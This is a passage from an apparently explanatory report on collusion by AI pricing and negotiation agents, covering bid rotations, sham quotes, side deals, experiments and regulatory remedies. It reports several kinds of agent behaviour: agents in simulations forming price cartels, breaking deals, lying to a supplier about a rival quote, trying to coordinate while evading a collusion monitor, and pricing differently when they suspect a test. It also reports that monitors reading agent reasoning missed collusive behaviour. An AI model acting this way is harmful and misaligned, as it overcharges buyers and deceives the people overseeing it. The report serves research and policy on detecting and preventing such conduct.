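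Bichler and colleagues ran that pairing, and each of their markets with more sellers, only once. Three agents with full records averaged 26 cents, while four all stayed at 36. These results are a reason not to rely on the number of sellers to bring prices down, though they don't show that a fourth seller raises them. Mixing different kinds of software isn't reliable protection either. When one of these agents faced a simple program that raised its price after every sale, the agent matched each increase, and both reached the 36-cent limit by round 21.

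### Cartel, misreading or slow learning

Researchers disagree about why prices stay high. One explanation is that the sellers have formed a self-enforcing cartel, in which each keeps its price up because a cut would cost it more than it gained. Calvano's Q-learning programs fit this explanation well, and Tran and Yu's audit confirms the fit. For language models, Fish and colleagues cite the concern the agents expressed about price wars and the way their prices move together as evidence. Keppo and colleagues' results add some support, since prices fell when an agent was impatient or couldn't see its rival.

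Agents may instead keep prices high because they misread the market. Their prices above the monopoly level, sensitivity to the currency and failure to take an obvious profit all suggest this. If so, no one is enforcing the high prices, and a seller that cut its price would earn more.

The remaining explanation is that the agents are still learning. Bichler and colleagues paired seven older learning algorithms in every combination, and 25 of the 28 pairings ended in the competitive range after ten million rounds. But pairs that learned only from their own profits typically took about 600,000 rounds to reach that range, which is 68 years at one price change an hour.

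Learning programs can also settle permanently on a mistaken strategy. Tran and Yu tested Q-learning programs in a simulated financial market, where a cartel of informed traders would place smaller orders than competitors would. The programs went 86% of the way from competition to the cartel outcome, although larger orders would have been more profitable and nobody would have punished them. Programs that considered only the current round, and so could not take future punishment into account, restricted their orders even more. They had tried large orders early on, got poor results by chance, and stopped placing them.

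Keppo and colleagues argue that high prices harm consumers regardless of the process that produced them. That is a good reason to measure prices first, but the right remedy depends on the process. Hiding sellers' prices from one another could weaken a cartel that relies on punishing price cuts. It would have no effect on an agent that already ignores its rival's prices, and it could further delay agents that are slow to learn competitive prices. In Bichler and colleagues' tests, pairs of algorithms that used their rivals' prices reached the competitive range within 10,000 rounds, far sooner than those that didn't.

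The explanation also affects whether prices might fall without intervention. A firm whose agent misreads the market is losing money and has a reason to buy a better one, which would undercut the others. In an enforced cartel, a better agent would calculate that undercutting is unprofitable. The evidence so far doesn't support a single explanation for all pricing agents. Tran and Yu found that most of the language models they tested were misreading the market rather than enforcing high prices, but they audited only one high-end model at full reasoning effort.

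### What simulated markets leave out

Most of these experiments have two sellers that change prices at the same time, with constant costs and no new competitors. Bichler and colleagues list other omissions, including limited stock, buyers' search for sellers, differences between customers, and firms that sell many products. In a real market, sellers may also be able to message each other.

Automated service marketplaces differ from the simulated markets in ways that could push prices in either direction. New providers can enter cheaply, and one with low costs could undercut a group of overpriced providers. Providers may also quote for each job in private, so rivals can't see a price cut or punish it. But a lower price wins business only if buyers notice it. In Magentic Marketplace, most buyer agents contacted only a few businesses and strongly favoured the first offer. If buyers behave like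 that, a provider gains little by cutting its price, and prices can stay high without any threat of a price war.

The best-known field evidence concerns older pricing software at German petrol stations. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) found that margins rose only where all local competitors had adopted algorithmic pricing, according to Keppo and colleagues. If the software had only helped each station predict demand, margins should also have risen where just one station used it, so the pattern looks more like reduced competition. However, the stations chose whether to adopt the software, so the areas where all of them did may have differed in other ways. Higher margins also don't show whether competitors would have punished a station that cut its price.

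Fish and colleagues report that a broader study by Adams, Fang, Liu and Wang (2026) found that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. The cause could be weaker competition, or software that was better at finding what customers would pay. Airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have begun using generative AI pricing tools, as has Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace. Keppo and colleagues think these uses are too recent to have produced enough public data for a similar field study of language-model agents.

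## Coordinated bids, sham quotes and side deals in negotiation

The pricing agents in the repeated game couldn't talk to each other. Agents that negotiate for work exchange messages all the time, so sellers can collude explicitly by agreeing on a price. Explicit collusion also includes one owner running several sellers and coordinating them without needing an agreement.

### Taking turns to win

Suppose three providers each spend $25 to clean a dataset, and every buyer asks all three for a quote and will pay up to $40. If competition holds the price at $26, the winner makes $1. Each provider wins a third of the jobs on average, so it earns about $0.33 per job it quotes on.

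In a bid rotation, the providers take turns winning. The one whose turn it is quotes $40, and the other two quote more, perhaps $42 and $45. The winner makes $15, so each provider averages $5 per job. The buyer sees three quotes that look like competition but pays $14 more than it would under real competition.

The provider that won the last job has the strongest temptation to cheat, because it must sit out two jobs before its next turn. By quoting $39.99 out of turn, it makes $14.99 at once. Suppose the other two respond by competing at $26 from then on. With the discount factor δ now applied from one job to the next, keeping to the rotation is at least as profitable when

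15δ²/(1 − δ³) ≥ 14.99 + (δ/3)/(1 − δ)

A seller that keeps to the rotation earns $15 on every third job, starting two jobs from now. A seller that steals a job gets that job plus an average of a third of a dollar on each later one. The rotation holds if the discount factor δ is at least about 0.77. Three sellers that share the work evenly in every period need a δ of only about 0.67, mainly because none of them has to wait.

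At a δ of 0.9, staying in the rotation is worth about $45 to the provider with the longest wait, and cheating is worth $18. But if costs and profits grow in proportion to the price, stealing a single job is more profitable than staying in the rotation once the job's price exceeds about $112. A provider outside the ring can also break it at any time by quoting $30.

Messages don't remove these temptations, but they let sellers agree on a price and the order of turns, which patience alone cannot do. Language models do propose such schemes. The LessWrong post *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents* describes a seller that set a minimum asking price and insisted on a "strict rotation" to keep prices up. The proposal alone doesn't show that the other sellers followed it or that buyers paid more.

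### One owner behind three quotes

The temptation to cheat disappears if one owner runs all three providers, since it makes $15 whichever of them wins. It can quote $40 under one name and send sham quotes of $43 and $45 under the others. The buyer agent picks the cheapest and tells its principal that it compared three quotes.

The scheme fails if the buyer also gets one genuine quote of $26, so the owner needs to crowd out honest rivals. Suppose the buyer picks three providers at random from six listings, and the owner controls three of them. The chance that all three quotes come from the owner is 5%. If the owner adds 24 more identities, it controls 27 of 30 listings, and the chance rises to 72%. Unverified identities are cheap to create, and the same accounts could also post Sybil reviews. The owner can also improve its chances by answering faster than anyone else, because buyer agents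 tend to favour the first offer.

### A buyer's limit, passed along

Providers can also collude by sharing what they learn about a buyer. A buyer agent might tell one provider that it can spend up to $40, reject that provider's offer and approach another. If the first provider tells the second about the limit, the second knows how much it can charge.

Suppose a provider with costs of $25 knows only that a buyer's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from $25 to $45. Its most profitable quote is $35, which half of all buyers will accept, so it earns $5 per buyer on average. If it knows each buyer's limit, it can charge exactly that and earn $10 on average. A buyer with a $40 limit then pays $40 instead of $35. A buyer with a $30 limit, who would have rejected $35, now gets the work done but is no better off, because it pays its full limit.

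Sharing the buyer's price limit helps sellers only if they also avoid undercutting one another. If one provider will do the job for $26, the buyer can pay that price even if every seller knows it could have paid $40.

Buyer agents may reveal their price limits without being asked. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026), 11 buyers and 11 sellers traded in a double auction, where both sides post prices and a trade happens when two prices meet. Each agent had a private limit. When the other side had made the first offer, GPT-5.4 agents opened at exactly their own limit in all but one case, which left them no profit if another agent accepted. The other agents saw the price but couldn't know it was a limit. In a private negotiation, a provider that had seen this habit many times could guess that a buyer's opening offer was its limit.

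### A payment the principal never sees

The buyer's own agent can be part of the scheme. Suppose two providers do equally good work, one for $30 and the other for $40. The more expensive one pays $5 to the company that runs the buyer's agent, and the agent hires it. The provider makes $10 after its costs and the payment, while the buyer receives a perfect file but overpays by $10.

The benefit in a side deal could also be a discount on computing time or a favourable rating. Commissions are common in ordinary trade, and a principal that knows about one can allow for it when reading its agent's recommendation, but here the principal doesn't know. Side deals also differ from prompt injection, which tricks an agent into a bad choice, because the company behind the agent wants it to make that choice.

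This kind of steering would be hard to tell from ordinary carelessness, since even an honest buyer agent may contact only a few providers. A principal that discovers it paid $40 when it could have paid $30 therefore has little evidence of a side deal.

### What sellers did when they could talk

Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, tested whether sellers would collude if they had the chance. Five sellers with costs of $80 per lot of metal faced five buyers who valued each lot at $100. In each of 30 rounds, the auction matched the highest bids with the lowest asking prices and set each trade's price halfway between the two. Each agent could trade one lot per round, which limited a session to 150 trades.

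OpenAI's GPT-4.1 controlled all ten agents in the main comparison. Their instructions were to maximise their company's profit and didn't suggest collusion. In ten sessions, each seller could send one message per round to all the other sellers. In another ten, sellers couldn't send messages.

The researchers then tested how the sellers behaved under oversight and under pressure. For oversight, the prompt warned sellers that the exchange was monitoring their messages and would revoke the licence of any seller it caught colluding. Another model scored the messages, and if it found clear collusion, all sellers could send only five characters at a time from then on. For pressure, each seller received a note from its chief executive threatening to shut the agent down if it didn't maintain healthy profit margins.

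The number of lots in the last column is a rough estimate from the average price and profit.

| Condition | Average price | Sellers' total profit | Lots sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | 79 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 | 43 |
| Messages and oversight | $86.24 | $365 | 58 |
| Messages and pressure | $96.26 | $378 | 23 |
| Messages, oversight and pressure | $96.16 | $450 | 28 |

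Sellers that could send messages asked for higher and increasingly similar prices. A separate model given only their private reasoning also detected significantly more signs of coordination. These sellers made less money, though the margins of error overlap for both price and profit. Buyers refused many of the high asking prices, and each lost sale wasted $20 of possible gains, so the attempt to collude hurt both sides.

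Oversight lowered the average price by about $4, a clearer effect than messages alone had. Some sellers kept trying to coordinate within the five-character limit. One planned a message inviting others to share information "without signaling collusion or price fixing". The experiment can't separate the effect of the warning from that of the message limit, because sellers in the oversight sessions faced both.

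Pressure from the chief executive had the largest effect on prices, and oversight hardly reduced it. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that sellers put satisfying their principal ahead of avoiding punishment. But the chief executive also told sellers in the note that inventory was limited and that management was tracking the average price of their trades. As the researchers acknowledge, this would give a seller reason to hold out for a high price even when acting alone. Principals can therefore push prices up without mentioning competitors, though sellers in this market made very few sales as a result.

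Mixing models gave buyers little protection. Prices averaged $91.44 when all the sellers used GPT-4.1, $88.63 when they all used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and $89.37 in a mixed group. The mixed group earned the highest average profit, but the margins of error overlap. Both models date from the first half of 2025.

### Whether a high price is evidence of a deal

Agrawal and colleagues treat $90, halfway between the sellers' cost and the buyers' valuation, as the competitive price. However, with five identical buyers and five identical sellers, any price from $80 to $100 lets all ten trade, so $90 is only one of many competitive prices under standard theory. An average of $90.52 is therefore weak evidence of collusion on its own.

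Struski and colleagues raise a broader objection. Their market had a competitive price of $2.00, and agents could only post offers. By the fifth and last round, trades averaged $2.24 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, $2.13 with GPT-5.4 mini and $1.82 with GPT-5.4. Human traders in Vernon Smith's original 1962 experiment had reached $2.03 by the same round. Language models can evidently miss the competitive price in either direction without messaging one another.

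The same objection applies when Agrawal and colleagues interpret a seller's one-cent cut in asking price, made when trade has stalled, as a signal to other sellers. In Struski's markets, the vast majority of improved offers, from both buyers and sellers, changed the price by one cent. GPT-5.4 agents haggled this way for so long that they completed an average of only two to four trades per round, out of a possible six.

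The difference between Agrawal's sessions with and without messages is more convincing than the comparison with $90, because both groups traded in the same market and any general clumsiness in trading should have affected both. The messages are also direct evidence of intent.

### Price deals in Vending-Bench Arena

Newer models have made similar deals in business simulations run by Andon Labs, an AI testing company. In its Vending-Bench Arena, each agent runs a vending machine at the same location for a simulated year. According to Futurism, Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, and the model wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!" *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview also formed cartels. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices and divided up markets with rivals, but less often.

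Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a contest between Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in which only Fable 5 initiated price collusion. NeuronFeed's *claude fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* reports that, in separate business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in ten.

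Fable 5 also falsely told a supplier that it had "a competing distributor quoting lower". In a service marketplace, a buyer that used a sham quote like this would cheat an honest provider. The buyer would need no extra accounts, because the provider can't see what its rivals have offered.

The next contest shows how fragile such deals can be. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing machines and could email one another under pseudonyms. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. TechCrunch, quoted by Reece (2026), reported that Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 and, when the others agreed, cut its own price to $2.14. Sol gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin for the chance to take its rivals' customers, and a provider in a bid rotation faces the same temptation.

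Andon Labs counted 11 broken agreements by Opus 5, two by Sol and one by Kimi K3, according to TechFeed. Opus 5 abandoned a deal with Kimi K3 and didn't tell it for a week, during which both of Kimi K3's rivals undercut it. The counts don't measure trustworthiness without the total number of agreements each model made. Opus 5 also offered a competitor a bulk discount if it followed Opus 5's retail prices. That resembles a side deal, but both agents would have been acting for their own businesses rather than against a principal.

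Nobody told these agents to fix prices, but they were under heavy pressure to succeed. In the test of Mythos Preview, the prompt threatened underperforming agents with shutdown, according to notes on Anthropic's safety report headed *Andon Labs*. This threat gives an agent a reason to make a deal that raises its profit, then break it if that puts it ahead of its rivals. Firms may give their purchasing or sales agents less extreme instructions, but Agrawal's results suggest that even a short note about profit margins can matter.

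It's also uncertain how well the behaviour predicts what agents would do with real customers. According to NeuronFeed, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then did it anyway and called it "market stabilization". The model apparently suspected that it was being tested and may have taken the rules less seriously. Petersson of Andon Labs replies that nobody has established whether models can tell a benchmark from real business as reliably as people tell a video game from life, TechFeed reports. Anthropic's assessment, which used a different kind of test, had found that Opus 5 behaved deceptively less often than the company's other recent models.

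### Agents told to help dishonest sellers

*When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (Ren, Xie and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that had orders to collude. Its standard simulation had 900 ordinary agents and 100 malicious ones. In the e-commerce version, malicious buyers had instructions to help dishonest sellers make money. These buyers could buy the sellers' products, rate them highly and give low ratings to good products from other sellers. Sellers could change their prices and spend less on making the product.

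Ren and colleagues compared two ways of organising the group. In one, a leader assigned tasks to the members. In the other, members watched what their partners did, shared lessons and decided for themselves. The group without a leader sold more and made larger profits, counting only purchases by ordinary buyers. The researchers attribute this to the wider variety of tactics its members tried. A fraud ring may therefore be able to work without a leader if its members share a goal.

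The experiment ran mainly on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. It started with the agreement already in place, so it is evidence of what colluding agents can achieve but not of how often agents would choose to collude. The researchers note that most recent work on collusion between language models is about agents that hide their communication from an overseer. *When AI Agents Collude Online* (2025), a related study, covers financial fraud by cooperating agents on social platforms rather than bidding or negotiation.

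Ren and colleagues came closest to testing several sellers with one owner, since their malicious buyers and sellers worked for the same side. But buyers in their market didn't ask for quotes or haggle, so the experiment didn't test sham quotes from such sellers. Neither their experiment nor Agrawal's auction tested sellers passing on a buyer's limit or a buyer agent steering work in return for a hidden benefit. The arithmetic for those schemes shows that agents would have a motive, but not how often they would act on it.

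## Preventing and detecting collusion

Sellers keep the price of a cleaning job at $40 only while each expects to lose by charging less. A marketplace operator sets many of the rules that shape that expectation, so it can sometimes weaken collusion without proving that it exists. If that fails, someone has to detect the collusion, and the law has to treat it as an offence.

### Changing the rules of the market

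The operator can hide each seller's prices from the others, which makes a price cut harder to notice and punish. If rivals notice only one cut in ten, two cleaners need a monthly discount factor of at least 0.91 to keep charging $40, so a factor of 0.9 is no longer enough.

Even when prices are hidden, sellers can infer a rival's price cut from their own sales. If ten buyers a month choose at random between two equally priced cleaners, a given cleaner will lose all ten about once in 1,000 months. A cleaner that suddenly sells nothing can be fairly sure that its rival has undercut it. Hiding prices works better when each seller gets few jobs, but even then a seller can pose as a buyer and ask for quotes. It also puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage, because they can't easily find out the going rate.

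The evidence on whether limiting sellers' information reduces collusion is mixed. Hiding rivals' prices roughly halved the price index in Bichler's tests. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) reports that giving sellers' learning programs more information about advertising bids increased collusion only slightly. It suggests that platforms change sellers' incentives instead, since controlling information probably won't achieve much.

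Less frequent price changes can make collusion harder to sustain because they delay retaliation. Four sellers need a discount factor of at least 0.75 between price changes to collude. At a monthly factor of 0.9, four cleaners who reprice every month can therefore sustain a price of $40. If the operator lets them reprice only once a quarter, the factor between price changes falls to 0.73 and the cartel fails. More patient sellers would hardly be affected. At a monthly factor of 0.99, eight sellers could collude even if they set prices once a year. Quarterly pricing would also force an honest provider whose computing costs jumped in the first week to work at a loss or stop selling until the next quarter.

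Private bids make it harder for colluding providers to enforce a bid rotation. If each provider sends the buyer one sealed quote, a member can win a job out of turn by quoting a lower price, and the others can't see which of them cheated. This works only if the operator doesn't publish the winner's name and price. That secrecy also prevents honest losers from learning why they lost and outsiders from checking that the operator ran the contest fairly. Sealed quotes don't stop one owner from bidding under three names. Detecting that requires identity checks.

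Entry helps because an outsider can break the ring by quoting $30. However, measures that deter fraud also deter entry. An $80 bond that keeps out rogue providers may also keep out an honest newcomer with little cash, and the established sellers can then charge more. Keppo and colleagues suggest that policymakers also encourage competing firms to use different kinds of pricing algorithm, though an operator would struggle to check which kind each seller uses.

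Finally, the operator can reward price cuts through its ranking. Suppose two cleaners each charge $40 and earn $75 a month. One cuts its price to $39, and the operator lists it first for eight months, whatever its rival does. If buyers take the top listing, that cleaner earns $140 a month. At a monthly discount factor of 0.9, those eight months are worth about $797, more than the $750 from staying at $40 forever. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) found that such rules lowered prices in simulations with Q-learning programs, but that the operator might have to take past behaviour into account and treat sellers unequally.

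The ranking rule has two drawbacks for buyers. During the eight months, it could steer them away from a rival charging $25. A ranking based on price also favours a provider that saves money where buyers can't check, for example by deleting supposed duplicates carelessly, so buyers may end up defrauded instead of overcharged.

The operator may not want lower prices either. With a 5% commission, it earns $20 from ten $40 jobs but only $15 from ten $30 jobs. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) describes how a platform that ranks listings for profit and sellers that write them for profit can together harm buyers more than either could alone, without communicating.

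### Three remedies tested on pricing agents

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, September 2026) tested a warning, a financial penalty and a new seller in the market that Fish and colleagues had used. Garra first repeated their comparison of two prompts using a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1, with 21 runs per prompt. With the prompt that told agents not to undermine profitability, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price of $1.47, and about 5% ended above the monopoly price of $1.92. With the prompt that mentioned the benefits of undercutting, 29% ended above the competitive price and none above the monopoly price. The wording of the prompt again affected prices, but these agents did not come as close to monopoly pricing as the GPT-4 agents had.

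Garra then tested each remedy in seven runs of 300 rounds per prompt and averaged the last 50 rounds. The warning was a message to agents that a regulator was monitoring the market and might penalise sustained high prices. The penalty reduced the profits that agents saw, with no explanation. The new seller was a simple program that picked a random price between $1.43 and $1.52 each round.

The table shows the results for the first prompt. The profits are estimates of what each agent would earn per round, before any penalty, if both charged the average price.

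| Remedy | Average price | Competitive price | Runs above competitive price | Profit per agent | Competitive profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.73 | $1.47 | 7 of 7 | $31.20 | $22.30 |
| Warning | $1.58 | $1.47 | 6 of 7 | $26.60 | $22.30 |
| Penalty | $1.51 | $1.47 | 3 of 7 | $23.70 | $22.30 |
| New seller | $1.33 | $1.39 | 0 of 7 | $12.40 | $13.90 |

The competitive price in the last row is lower, at $1.39 instead of $1.47, because a third seller takes some of the customers. Using $1.47 as the benchmark would overstate how far the new seller pushed the agents' prices below the competitive level. The agents priced below even $1.39 and earned less than competitive profits. Garra notes that prices this low may not be the right goal for a regulator.

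With the second prompt, prices averaged $1.40 without any remedy, already below the competitive level. The warning and the penalty raised them slightly, while the new seller lowered them to $1.29.

The result for the new seller looks inconsistent with Keppo's finding that three patient agents reached the full monopoly price for their market. The results probably differ because Garra's new seller ignored other sellers' prices and stayed near the old competitive level, whereas a third language-model agent can raise its prices along with the other two. To copy this remedy, an operator would need to run a provider that did real jobs and never joined in a price rise, so it would be competing with its own customers.

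### How the penalty works

Garra based the penalty on a model of cartels by the economist Joseph Harrington, in which damages grow with the size and duration of the overcharge. Each agent carries a running total of harm, X, which changes every round:

new X = 0.9 × old X + 0.15 × overcharge per unit × units sold

The agent's profit then falls by d × X, where d is the chance that the regulator detects the overcharging. After the first 24 rounds, d is 2% plus 0.8 times the amount by which the average price index over the last 25 rounds exceeds 0.2. Sudden price rises increase d further.

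Suppose both agents hold their price at $1.73. Each overcharges by about 26 cents on 43 units, or $11 a round. That adds $1.65 to X every round, while X loses a tenth of its old total, so it levels off at about $16.50. The price index is 0.57, which makes d about 0.31. The penalty is therefore about $5.20, and the agent's profit falls from $31.20 to $26.

That is still more than the $22.30 it would earn at the competitive price. At the monopoly price, the penalty would be about $16.30, leaving only $17.40. The rule therefore makes a full cartel unprofitable but leaves a moderate one worthwhile. By the same calculation, two agents acting together would earn the most by charging about $1.65, where each would keep $26.90. Garra's agents ended at $1.51, well below that, so they probably weren't working out their best response to the rule. They saw only that high prices brought disappointing profits,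 and Garra found no clear sign in their plans that they had recognised a regulator.

### What these tests can support

The result for the new seller is hard to attribute to chance, since the number of runs above the competitive price fell from seven to none. The fall from seven to three under the penalty could more easily be due to chance. Garra's significance tests compare the two prompts under each remedy, but they don't compare the remedies with having no remedy. Garra describes the estimates as exploratory and the penalty's settings as reasonable rather than optimal.

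A different model responded differently to similar remedies. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports 20 runs per condition with a small version of DeepSeek-R1 in the same two-seller market. Its agents charged $1.67 by default and $1.62 when told that someone would monitor them, a difference within the margin of error. When told to avoid collusion, they raised their price to $1.90. Given how erratically they priced, this was above the most profitable level for the pair, so buyers paid more and the sellers gained less. The same kind of instruction worked better on GPT-5.4. Fines set by another copy of the same model, usually a few percent of profit, hardly changed prices.

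These experiments justify piloting payoff-based penalties and not relying on warnings, but they don't show how large a penalty a regulator should set in a real market. Garra's formula requires both the competitive and the monopoly price. The experimenter could calculate these from the demand equation, but nobody has that equation for data cleaning.

### What prices and bids can reveal

An operator can screen its records for suspicious patterns, such as prices that rise together or providers that take turns winning. Suppose three equally good cleaners compete for jobs, and each has an independent one-in-three chance of winning any job. By chance, they will win in strict rotation in about one of every 120 sets of six jobs, so an operator that screens 1,000 honest groups this way would flag about eight of them. With sets of 12 jobs, the chance of a strict rotation falls to about one in 89,000.

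Even a longer record doesn't rule out innocent explanations. A small provider that has just won a job may be too busy to bid seriously for the next one, which produces a rotation without any agreement. The operator can check whether the losers had spare capacity and whether their quotes made sense given their costs. A real ring can also avoid the screen by choosing its winners at random and sharing the profits.

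Parallel prices are even weaker evidence of collusion. If three cleaners use the same AI model and an increase in its price adds $5 to their costs per job, all three may charge $5 more on the same day. Honest sellers' prices may also move together because they face the same surge in demand or get the same pricing advice from the same model. If only one provider's costs fall and it doesn't cut its price, that is more informative, though it may simply have no spare capacity.

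Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, propose a test that doesn't require sellers' prices to look alike. The auditor checks whether a seller could have made more profit by consistently replacing each price it charged with a different one. They call the missed profit calibrated regret. For example, a cleaner whose costs are $25 a job makes a profit of $75 a month by selling five jobs at $40. If it could have sold ten at $39.99, it would have made $149.90, so its regret is $74.90. A seller that makes the best response to its market has zero regret.

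The test can flag both an enforced cartel and an agent that is misreading the market, because both pass up an immediate gain from cutting the price. A failed test is useful to an operator that wants lower prices, but treating it as proof of wrongdoing would be unfair. The test also covers only one period of trading, so an algorithm that passes could fail later.

The auditor must also estimate what a seller would have sold at prices it never charged. An earlier version of the test required sellers to use every possible price occasionally, so an honest firm that always ends its prices in 99 cents would fail. A seller passes the 2025 version if the highest regret consistent with the data is low.

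Unknown costs create the opposite problem, because a seller that charges too much can pass the audit by overstating its costs. If the cleaner claims that each job costs it $39.98 instead of $25, its calculated regret at a price of $40 disappears. Hartline and colleagues found that Q-learning programs that charged too much could pass when the auditor allowed a wide enough range of costs. They conclude that regulators may have to investigate what costs are reasonable in a particular market.

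### Undercutting tests, messages and reasoning

An operator with a copy of a seller's agent can run Tran and Yu's enforcement test, in which a rival cuts its price and the tester checks whether the agent responds more strongly than it would under ordinary competition. In a live market, the operator would have to arrange a real price cut, and the seller's response might have other causes.

Messages can provide direct evidence of an agreement. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) proposes that markets where agents license creative works keep negotiation logs that an auditor can inspect. It also proposes that major operators of AI agents submit their pricing and negotiation algorithms for review. The logs would expose an openly proposed rotation, but they would also contain prices and customers' private limits, so a leak could help sellers collude.

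Agents' written reasoning is much less reliable evidence. In the certification paper, researchers altered a model's internal processing so that its prices ranged from nearly competitive to strongly collusive, and seven AI judges reading its reasoning didn't detect the change.

### Who should monitor and report

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (August 2026) sets out who could control the risks when different organisations' agents deal with one another. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues at the Gradient Institute wrote the framework for Australia's industry department. It is guidance and doesn't create legal duties.

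For collusion, they start from the problem that the firm running a colluding agent usually benefits from it. Voluntary monitoring is therefore likely to fail, and the marketplace's terms have to make it compulsory. Their controls divide the work as follows:

- The seller logs and reviews its agent's messages, reasoning and other outputs, and tests whether the agent behaves differently when told that nobody is watching.
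- The marketplace's agreement obliges every seller to do this and to share the monitoring data.
- The marketplace's own systems look across all sellers for matching price moves and linked bids, and can suspend the agents involved.

In their example, several retailers' sales agents separately learn that rivals match price cuts and often follow price rises. If a seller finds this logic in its agent's reasoning, it must tell the marketplace and withdraw the agent. If nobody finds it, the marketplace's monitoring is meant to detect the matching price rises and trigger an automatic suspension.

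The division of work makes sense, but the automatic suspension is risky. If costs rose for all sellers, it could suspend every honest seller at once and leave buyers with nobody to hire. An operator could instead use the same signal to start a review or temporarily limit further price rises. Reid and colleagues also warn against training agents to avoid detection by the monitor, since that may teach them to collude less openly.

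The framework assumes that sellers have agreed to common rules. An open registry may have nobody with the power to suspend an agent. Even where somebody has that power, a ban does little to deter a seller that can return under a new name. *Institutional AI* (2026) lists changing identities and the difficulty of attributing conduct to a particular agent among the open problems for measures against collusion.

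### Where the law draws the line

In the United States and many other jurisdictions, liability for collusion depends on overt communication, according to Hartline and colleagues. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) likewise says that current legal theory focuses on explicit agreements and that tacit collusion remains legal. For example, three cleaners' agents that agree by message to charge $40 have formed a cartel, but if each agent decides by itself not to undercut the others, the sellers have probably broken no law, even though the buyer pays the same price.

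One practical reason is that high prices have many lawful causes, and a court can't easily order a firm to ignore its competitors' prices. Lawmakers could also assume that firms would find it hard to keep prices high without talking to one another, but pricing agents weaken that assumption.

Shared pricing software falls between the two cases. The cleaners might never contact one another but all send their private sales data to one company, which recommends a price to each. The US Justice Department alleged this kind of arrangement in 2024 when it sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. In a proposed settlement announced in November 2025, RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' current private data to recommend rents, to train its models only on private data at least a year old, and to accept a court-appointed monitor. The settlement targets the exchange of information,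 so it wouldn't apply to independent agents that respond to public prices.

California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, regulates "common pricing algorithms", meaning pricing methods used by two or more firms that draw on competitors' data. It prohibits using them as part of an agreement to restrain trade and bars anyone from coercing a firm into adopting a recommended price. It also makes collusion cases easier to bring without direct evidence of a conspiracy. It is less clear how the definition applies to three sellers whose separate agents run on the same general-purpose model, though using the same model is not in itself an agreement.

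European law also requires coordination, though the contact can be indirect. In 2016, the EU's highest court considered a Lithuanian travel-booking system whose operator had messaged agencies about a cap on discounts and then built the cap into the software. The court held that agencies that knew about the message could be presumed to have colluded unless they distanced themselves from it, for instance by objecting. A marketplace that told its cleaners not to discount below $40 could implicate both them and itself in the same way.

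A firm that uses an agent is still responsible for what the agent does. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors compare a pricing algorithm to an employee or consultant working under the firm's direction, and hold the firm liable for what the algorithm does. In Britain, the competition authority fined a poster seller in 2016 for agreeing with a rival not to undercut each other on Amazon, a deal the two firms had carried out with repricing software.

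In that case, people made the agreement and software applied it. The case is harder when an agent proposes a price deal on its own, as the vending-machine agents did. The firm would have difficulty arguing that it wasn't responsible for its agent's messages, but Jurcys and Fenwick point out that the traditional idea of intent may not fit an AI system. Regulators are still studying the subject. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) cites a 2025 European Commission call for tenders on modern pricing and the risks of collusion.

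### Whether to certify pricing agents before use

The law often can't reach agents that collude without communicating, so some researchers want to test agents before they enter a market. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* proposes requiring firms to show through behavioural tests that their agents price competitively. The tests would stay off the public internet and change often, so developers couldn't train for them. Each agent would face copies of itself as well as rivals known to be competitive or collusive. The certificate would cover a fixed prompt, and changing the prompt or retraining the model would void it.

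The case for certification is that it prevents harm that may be impossible to prove later. It also avoids the question of intent, because the examiner looks only at prices and profits. The examiner needs to check both. In the researchers' experiments, agents that were given a definition of a cartel and told to avoid collusion charged $2.07, well above the monopoly price, but their average profit index was only 0.01, so an examiner who looked only at profits would have passed them.

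Agents can also learn to price competitively, at least in the laboratory. The researchers adjusted the model's internal processing, which lowered its average price to $1.49 and its profit index to 0.01. The method also worked with three sellers, at other price scales and on another family of models, but it worked less well on very small models.

One objection is that simulated markets leave out uncertain demand, differing costs and changing competitors, so an agent might fail the test and still behave well in practice. The researchers reply that real markets can also make collusion easier, for example through stable groups of competitors and predictable demand. That is possible, but it doesn't show that the test predicts what an agent will do in a particular marketplace. In Keppo's results, prices depended heavily on the number and type of sellers, which suggests that a certificate from one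 kind of market may be a poor guide to an agent's behavior in another.

Critics also object that certification would hold software to a stricter standard than people, who may lawfully follow a competitor's price. The researchers answer that the law lets people do this because price-following is hard for them to sustain and hard to prove, whereas agents can do it reliably. Tran and Yu's audit weakens that reply because most of the language models they tested were misreading the market, a mistake that better agents could correct without regulation.

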